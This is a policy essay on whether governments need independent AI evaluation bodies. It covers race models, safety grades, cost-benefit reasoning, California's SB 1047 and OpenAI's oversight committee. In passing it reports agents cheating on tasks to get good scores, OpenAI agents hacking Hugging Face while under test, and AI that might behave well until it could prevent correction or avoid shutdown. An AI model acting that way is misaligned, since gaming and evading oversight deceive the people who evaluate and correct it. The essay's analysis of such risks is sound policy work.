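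Outsiders can also compare companies. The safety company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat to get a good score instead of completing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This kind of cheating is far from an existential threat, but a minister or a customer would have struggled to find the ranking in the companies' separate reports.

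The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, found that almost none has a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay their outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside tests relate to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. An evaluation body reduces the developer's advantage only after it gets access to a system.

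### Why rivals punish caution

Caution takes time, which a less careful rival can use to pull ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, winning depends more on capability than on taking risks.

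Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the risk of disaster is now higher by x. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), with s capped at 1. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk,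 while having five teams instead of two, with e still at 1, raises it to 80%.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks to make up for it. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs only enough of a margin to hold off the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk. These are the results for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2:

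| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but the order of the other two can reverse when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

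One argument against an evaluation body publishing detailed capability scores before release is that a company that learns it is falling behind may rush its own release. Shevlane and colleagues shared this concern. They suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. The effect may be small in practice, because companies already advertise their benchmark scores. The exception is unreleased models, which an evaluation body would most want to see.

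The model also includes no one who could enforce a rule. If a regulator made every team keep its safety level at 0.9 or higher, the risk could not exceed 10%, whatever the teams knew about each other. A body that checks precautions would therefore help more than one that ranks capabilities, if someone can act on its findings and no serious competitor escapes the rule.

Developers have behaved much as the model predicts. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached danger limits, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Such an agreement would need an inspector that all the companies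 trust.

A government can also slow several rivals at once. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had already asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. When both companies face similar demands, neither loses as much to the other by complying, though a foreign competitor may still gain. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before the US Congress would go further and let a new regulator block dangerous models.

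### Failures that nobody can learn from

Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed what they did. No one would be left to study an extinction, and survivors who had permanently lost control of AI could not act on what they learned. If each of 20 generations of AI systems carried a 1% risk of such an outcome, the total risk would be about 18%. If tests caught half of the dangerous systems and developers held those back, the total would fall to about 10%.

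Testing a system before release is useful because it produces a small failure under controlled conditions, which developers can study as they would an accident. But testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that nobody can anticipate every path to extreme harm, especially with systems that may find strategies of their own.

People may learn some of the same lessons from smaller accidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR could investigate and OpenAI could pause some of its training. The argument from irreversibility is therefore weaker if serious failures get worse in steps, with each one giving warning of the next, and stronger if a system could behave well until it was able to prevent correction, because there might then be no warning.

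### From test results to decisions

Finding a danger is useful only if someone acts on it. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. "Extreme" meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so most of the harms they had in mind were catastrophic rather than existential.

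They connected the results to four areas of decision:

- **Training.** Developers test smaller or earlier models to forecast what a planned one will do, then test the new model at intervals while training it. If the results are worrying, they delay or pause the run, change the training method or build a weaker model. An outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs.
- **Release.** Test results inform a decision on whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The developer widens access gradually, keeps testing and can withdraw the model. Use inside the company may need the same checks, for example if a coding assistant could insert hidden flaws.
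- **Transparency.** Developers report alarming results to regulators and other companies, share their risk assessments for criticism before release, and publish findings for scientists to study.
- **Security.** A dangerous model needs stronger protection against thieves and disloyal staff. The model itself may also be a threat, so developers limit its access to networks and prepare to shut it down quickly.

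The hardest part of this plan is delaying a training run after a bad result. Delay costs money, and the competitive pressures described above discourage it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that governments require external audits and make clear that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks. Without such requirements, the developer commissions the test, reads the result and decides whether to act on it.

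Beth Barnes, who led the evaluation team that later became METR, set out a related plan in early 2023. She thought it should be somebody's job to look at each model and decide whether it could kill everyone. She reasoned that a company might release such a system either because its staff wrongly believe it is safe, or because they know it is risky but expect a competitor to do something worse. A good test addresses the mistaken belief directly. It also gives rivals something precise to agree on in advance, such as taking stronger precautions once a model can copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and avoid shutdown.

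This conditional agreement was the plan's main addition. Companies that disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still sign it, because those who expect no danger also expect that the condition will never be triggered. Barnes hoped that friendly companies would adopt a standard first and that governments would then make it compulsory. Developers made conditional promises in the following years, but they wrote the conditions themselves and could change them, and four developers have now done so.

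### Expert opinion and the developers' grades

Specialists in AI safety supported outside testing early on. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts in April and May 2023 to judge 50 practices for companies trying to build human-level AI, and 51 replied. Of those who answered, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 98% agreed to the same degree that they should have third-party audits.

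The result is less impressive than the percentage suggests. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they knew and that those most interested may have been the most likely to reply. They looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, which left out most critics of the field and most engineers from aviation or nuclear power. About half of the respondents (25) worked at AI companies. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, but the statements were abstract and mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents could support an audit without saying who should run it or how long it might delay a product.

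The survey is better evidence against the claim that company staff reject outside scrutiny. On average, company staff agreed with the practices more strongly than academics did. They were less supportive of notifying a government before releasing a powerful model, scoring 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics. However, the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

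The Future of Life Institute's grades are evidence of whether companies are managing existential risk without an outside body. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers evidence up to 3 June. Its existential safety grade is based on each company's strategy, monitoring and control of its own systems, technical safety research and support for outside research.

| Developer | Grade for existential safety |
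|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D |
| Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition, so the best grades have hardly changed. The July panel called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate".

The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and some of its graders, such as David Krueger, are prominent in warning of extinction. A panel of sceptics would probably have graded differently or rejected the category. The graders also relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies claimed, so a company may have received an F for disclosing nothing rather than for doing nothing. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to modify, objected that the framework doesn't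 suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The grades show that no leading developer has published a plan that this panel found convincing, but they aren't evidence that an outside body would produce a better one.

### Weighing the cost

Governments already put a price on lowering small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Officials use such values to decide, for example, whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction.

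The same method gives a break-even point for an evaluation body. At £2 million per life, preventing the deaths of everyone in a country of 68 million people is worth £136 trillion. A body that costs £100 million a year breaks even if it lowers the annual risk of everyone's death by about 7 in 10 million (£100 million divided by £136 trillion).

Official figures change this somewhat. The Office for National Statistics puts the British population at about 69 million, and the Department for Transport values a prevented road death at a little over £2 million. The Associated Press comparison of the British and American institutes implies a British budget of about £60 million. The United States has about 340 million people, and its transport department values a life saved at more than $13 million.

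| | Round figures | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 68 million | 69 million | 340 million |
| Value of preventing one death | £2 million | £2 million | $13 million |
| Annual cost of the body | £100 million | £60 million | $10 million |
| Reduction in annual risk needed | 7 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million | 2 in 1 billion |

How demanding a reduction of 4 in 10 million is depends on the size of the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. That is about 0.04% a year if spread evenly, and the British institute would need to remove roughly a thousandth of that annual risk. On the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, it would need to remove a little under 1%. These calculations leave out people in other countries, future generations and catastrophes short of extinction. Including any of them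 would strengthen the case for the institute.

They also leave out costs outside the body's budget, which could be much larger. Suppose its tests delayed useful products and cost Britain 0.1% of national income, or about £3 billion a year. The break-even point would rise about fiftyfold, to 2 in 100,000. The body would then have to remove about 6% of the risk on the experts' figure, or nearly half on the superforecasters'. A laboratory that only tests and advises is easy to justify on these terms, but justifying a regulator that can hold back every new system requires either a higher estimate of the risk or good evidence that its decisions work.

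*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones's model weighs the cost of AI safety work against how far it lowers the risk. Even without giving any value to future generations, the model supports spending at least 1% of national income a year on all such work in most of his scenarios. For Britain that would be about £30 billion, some 500 times the institute's budget.

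In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley considered a package of American measures against several kinds of catastrophe, costing up to $400 billion. They judged that it would lower existential risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 330,000 American lives in expectation. That is around $1.2 million per life, far below the official value of a life. They favoured this cost-benefit method over arguments from Bostrom's astronomical numbers of possible future lives because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would not accept.

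Jones looks for the best level of spending, while Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given package is worth its cost. Both analyses support spending far more than governments now do, but neither shows that an evaluation body is the best use of the money. The same £60 million might do more good if spent on vaccine research or on protecting computer networks.

### Objections to the calculation

Nobody has measured how much any evaluation body lowers the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If humanity survives, the reason may be that the body prevented a disaster or that there was none to prevent. Evaluators can count the faults they find and the releases they delay. The UK institute, for example, found weaknesses that could have helped people make biological weapons, but converting that finding into a change in the probability of extinction would be guesswork. A break-even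 figure partly avoids this problem, because a government only has to judge whether the true effect is likely to be larger than that figure, though the figure doesn't show how much larger.

A related worry is that tiny probabilities can justify any project. At the British figures, anyone who claims to lower the risk of everyone's death by 1 in a million could ask for £138 million a year, and no one could prove the claim wrong. The calculation does rule out some projects, because if the entire annual risk from some source were 1 in a billion, no institution could reduce it by 4 in 10 million. Where the risk may be larger, a government should ask for a plausible account of how the project would lower it, with evidence for the steps that can be checked. An evaluation body can offer some of that evidence, since it finds faults and developers have fixed some of them.

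The body might also increase the risk. Shevlane and colleagues warned that too much faith in evaluations could lead developers to release risky models under a "false sense of security". If a body catches 20% of dangerous systems but its approval makes developers and governments less careful about the rest, a 25% rise in the remaining risk would cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger rise would mean the body does net harm. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Publishing test methods carelessly could teach attackers how to bring out dangerous abilities.

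A body can limit this harm by reporting what it did not test and by refusing to certify systems as safe. How well this works depends on how others use its reports, since a company can still advertise that its model went through government testing. The break-even figure of 4 in 10 million therefore applies to the body's net effect, after subtracting any risk it adds.

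## Deciding whether it is too early for such a body

Even a body that is worth its cost can be started at the wrong time. Opponents of early action usually call it "premature", but they mean different things by the word. Some think the threat is distant or imaginary. Some say that nobody can estimate it well enough to base policy on it, and others that addressing it takes money and attention away from harms AI already causes. Others accept the danger but fear that rules written now will put wrong guesses into law. All these objections came up in California in 2024, when the state nearly created an oversight board for frontier systems.

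### California's Senate Bill 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of those models. It required developers to write a safety protocol, plan tests and make sure they could shut the model down completely before they trained it. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

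The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Leaders of the two houses would have chosen the other four, including two academics. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Each year, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, the rules for auditors and the safety guidance, subject to the board's approval. The board would not have tested models or licensed releases.

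Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged a veto, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would harm the state's young AI companies. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes that OpenAI also opposed it. KQED reported that some people in the industry who had themselves raised safety concerns now dismissed the worries behind the bill as science fiction. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had criticised an earlier draft for setting up a "totally new regulatory body", which Wiener later replaced with the board. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and Wiener called it "light touch".

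Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to selecting models by cost and computing power, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the strict standards would apply to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and gave the work of the US AI Safety Institute as an example. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but raised no specific objection to it.

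Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's threshold was partly right. The state agency could have changed the computing-power threshold each year, but the $100 million minimum cost would have changed only with inflation. A cheap model trained from scratch would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restricting how people use AI, instead of how companies develop it, leaves the state with no way to enforce its rules on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

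Newsom asked researchers led by Li to propose new safeguards, Fortune reported, and a year later he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. To meet opposition, legislators had dropped its requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue that makes a company a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill kept whistleblower protections, a duty to report incidents, and a threshold based on computing power, the feature Newsom had criticised most. It did not set up an oversight board. This suggests that the powers in SB 1047 mattered at least as much to its defeat as the timing.

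### The threat may be distant or illusory

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that the arrival of general intelligence "is not going to be an event" and would take years or perhaps decades. The year before, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes both remarks and cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. These doubts are about particular methods, and developers now also train models on images and reward them for correct proofs and working code. A system that could break into computer networks, for instance, could also be very dangerous even if it didn't match people at everything else.

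Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more thorough case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because an invention has little effect until companies build products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

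Safety concerns also slow adoption. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones well. In their example, if a robot steals paperclips from a shop when told to fetch some quickly, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by looking inside the model and using other AI systems to detect it.

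Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. This comparison supports having someone to make the observations. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor AI failures, build early-warning systems and hire more technical experts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that voluntary tests before release are a fairly mild intervention and could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. They oppose licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Their argument therefore counts against a powerful regulator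 much more than against a state laboratory.

Slow adoption also protects less in some settings than in others. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. A developer doesn't have to wait either, since it can use a new model in its own research immediately. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if it doesn't remain similar to earlier technologies.

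President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 4 October 2026 he announced a federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, to keep the United States ahead in AI. Calling the warnings a hoax does not identify which premise of the argument is false, so readers cannot check the claim. A few days earlier, Trump had announced an accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking others. Such an accord would make little sense if there were no danger at all.

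### The probabilities may be too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction well enough to justify limiting people's freedom. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can use physics and records of thousands of smaller impacts to work out how often huge asteroids strike, but no comparable theory covers how AI and governments will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

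Forecasters' track records do not show whose estimate of existential risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred. The second forecaster's average logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, is then worse by only about 0.01², or 0.0001, a difference that chance can easily obscure. It would take around 100 million forecasts (1/0.01⁴) to be confident that the first was better, or about a trillion using the Brier score, another common measure.

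*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who predicts AI progress accurately. This is true of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree people can forecast, but a good record of predicting benchmark results is weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of extinction. A better reply is that treating the risk as zero is also an estimate, with no better support than other estimates.

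Whether the uncertainty matters depends on what the numbers are used to justify. With the British figures used earlier, the institute breaks even if it lowers the annual risk of everyone's death by about 4 in 10 million. The regulator in the same calculation also delayed useful products, at a cost of about £3 billion a year. If the risk is spread evenly until 2100, the institute and the regulator would each have to remove the following share of it to break even.

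| Risk of extinction by 2100 | Share the institute must remove | Share the costly regulator must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 0.25% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 1 in 30,000 | about 100% | impossible |

A government can accept the case for the institute without deciding whether the optimistic or the pessimistic experts are right, if it thinks the institute could remove a percent or two of the risk. The case for the regulator depends on whether the 12% or the 0.25% estimate is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can reliably tell. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Testing for weaknesses that criminals could exploit fits that description.

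### The work may crowd out present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three co-authors replied that talk of powerful future minds hid the harm companies were already doing, for example by exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. The AI Now Institute has also pressed governments to deal with systems already in use. Brookings accepts that governments must eventually face existential risk, but recommends spending most of their limited time and money on more urgent problems.

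This objection holds only if work on extinction displaces other work. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. US state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The extinction debate did not stop legislators from working on other problems, although nobody can know what other bills they might have written without it.

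Money is unlikely to be the main constraint, because the British institute costs about £60 million a year, a tiny part of public spending. People who can test frontier systems are much harder to find, and one who spends a year on loss of control can't spend it checking whether software that screens job applicants discriminates. Some tests address both present dangers and loss of control. For example, a test for weaknesses that help criminals attack hospitals may also show whether an AI system could escape human control. Discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions have much less in common with an extinction threat, so a country that cares about them needs other staff and institutions to deal with them.

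### Early rules may harden around wrong guesses

The history of encryption is good evidence for this objection. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how courts and officials later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the original policy had lasted, it would have weakened the security of nearly everyone who uses the internet.

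Waiting can do just as much harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Legislators face the same dilemma with AI. In 2024 they could not know which models would be dangerous, but if they wait until AI agents run much of the economy, switching those agents off may itself do great damage.

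Narayanan and Kapoor compare how regulators handled two earlier uses of AI. American regulators began overseeing self-driving cars early. They gathered evidence, set standards and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful. With social media, regulators acted slowly while companies competed to make their feeds rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm those algorithms did, partly because it is much harder to trace a social problem to a feed than a crash to a car.

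Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. A body that only gathers information does well by that standard, since its staff can replace a bad test within weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to repeal a bad law. The body still has drawbacks. Developers must spend time answering its questions, its files may attract thieves, and the government may later give it powers that its founders never intended. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this kind of escalation and ask supporters of intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

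### When advanced AI might arrive

Whether a body is premature also depends on how soon it will have something dangerous to test. In an April 2026 update, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months. If that trend continued, AI systems that can do 16-hour tasks would progress to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, after 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 15 months. Clark gives a similarly short timeline, estimating an over 60% chance that AI research will need no people by the end of 2028.

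The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects human-level AI to take much longer. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could become very dangerous well before it met that standard.

Definitions explain some of the other differences between forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the site defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

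Past forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they did not have them by 2023. The experts and superforecasters who thought AI was very unlikely to achieve a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 underestimated its progress. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, by Anthropic's own count, AI systems were doing about a quarter of its research and development on their own. Even if the true share is much lower, Brookings' conclusion that there was "plenty of time" now seems less certain.

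*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that agents would be "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025. Whether this was right depends on what counts as help. By May 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but as of March it had done almost none of the company's research on its own. With forecasts this uncertain, a government needs a plan that would work reasonably well whether dangerous systems arrive in 2028 or 2050.

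### How long it takes to get ready

The United Kingdom set up its taskforce in April 2023. The institute that grew out of it published its first test results 13 months later, in May 2024. Its first joint report with the American institute on a model tested before release came out in November 2024, 19 months after the taskforce was set up. This was fast for a government, and the taskforce had generous funding and the prime minister's support.

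AI abilities can change much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules a system has to discover for itself. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. The best score reached 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard test conditions. A government that waited for a clear sign would have had even less time, because the best score was still about 30% in late July.

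A dangerous ability that developed at the same speed would arrive 5 months after its first sign. If a government began to build a body only when it saw that sign, and the body took 19 months to get ready, the country would have no working body for the first 14 months of danger. Even if the body took only 13 months, as the first British results did, the gap would be 8 months. Waiting would be safe only if the ability took at least as long to develop as the body.

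Starting early costs money, so a government also needs to know how early it can afford to start. On the median AI expert's estimate, the risk is 0.04% a year. If a working body removed 1% of that risk, a figure invented for this example, 14 months without the body would cost Britain about £640 million in expected deaths, at £2 million per life. That would fund the institute for more than ten years. On the superforecasters' median, the same gap would cost about £80 million, or a little over one year's budget. To avoid such a gap, someone who agrees with the experts should accept starting the body a decade too early, and someone who agrees with the superforecasters only about a year.

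Both results probably understate the case for starting early, because the gap falls in a period when danger has already arrived and the annual risk is likely to be above average. But the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 may be misleading, because puzzle scores do not measure danger and developers often improve quickly on a new benchmark once they focus on it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the abilities easiest to measure are often the least like real work. If dangerous abilities develop over several years instead of months, a government would have time to respond to the first signs.

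The argument also applies to countries that already have a laboratory. If a test takes a year to build and models reach the top score six months after it is ready, the laboratory must start on the replacement before the first test is finished. Experienced staff can build the replacement faster than a new team, which is another reason to hire staff before the need is urgent.

### Signs of bad timing

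A government can decide in advance what would change its mind. Each of the following observations would suggest that a body had started either too early or too late.

| | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults** | For several years, the body finds no serious fault that developers had missed | Serious faults come to light through accidents and attacks before tests find them |
| **Abilities** | Scores on dangerous tasks stay flat for years | Models reach the top score before staff can build a harder test |
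| **Access** | Companies delay models that later prove harmless | Companies use models widely before outside testers finish |
| **Rules** | Officials keep changing thresholds because they catch the wrong models | Officials write their first rules after a disaster |

No single observation would show whether it is too early for such a body. If tests find no serious faults for a year, that could mean that models are safe or that the tests are poor. If a delayed model turns out to be harmless, that may be because the developer used the delay to fix it. It would help to keep a public record of what each test found, how long it took and what the developer did next.

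The record up to October 2026 suggests that laboratories that test and advise did not start too early. The British institute found weaknesses that a developer fixed before launch. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished work on one model only after it had been widely used inside the company, and METR investigated the Hugging Face attack after it had happened. Both are signs that outside scrutiny came late. There is much less evidence about regulators that can block a release, because governments have mostly asked developers to delay their models and seldom ordered them to.

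## Choosing the kind of body and its legal powers

A body may be able to inspect a model but not delay its release, or it may have the power to delay a release but know too little to use it well. Any design can be judged by what the body can see, what it can make a developer do, what it can stop, and who it answers to. Who it answers to matters because someone must be able to correct its bad decisions, and because whoever appoints its members or funds it may also be able to weaken it. Existing bodies range from small committees of a developer's own directors to a European regulator that can require a company to withdraw a model.

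### Oversight boards inside developers

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company that had built ChatGPT. On paper, few companies have had a more powerful overseer. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that human-level AI benefits all of humanity, and no duty to investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the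 board.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous system. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors acted within their discretion, and concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. The directors had to reverse it because employees, and the investor that supplied the computing power, could take the work elsewhere. The directors also knew less about the company than an outsider might assume. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

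OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model, which is much easier for staff to accept than the removal of a popular chief executive. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that kept control of OpenAI when it reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the reorganisation in return for promises. OpenAI made its promises to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

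Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the reorganisation, explains that under these agreements the company's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. According to Mondaq, the Foundation alone appoints those directors and can remove them. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee would have the right to halt the release of models.

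The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. In 2026 he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had delayed other models too, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay models in practice, although the public still doesn't know which ones it delayed or why.

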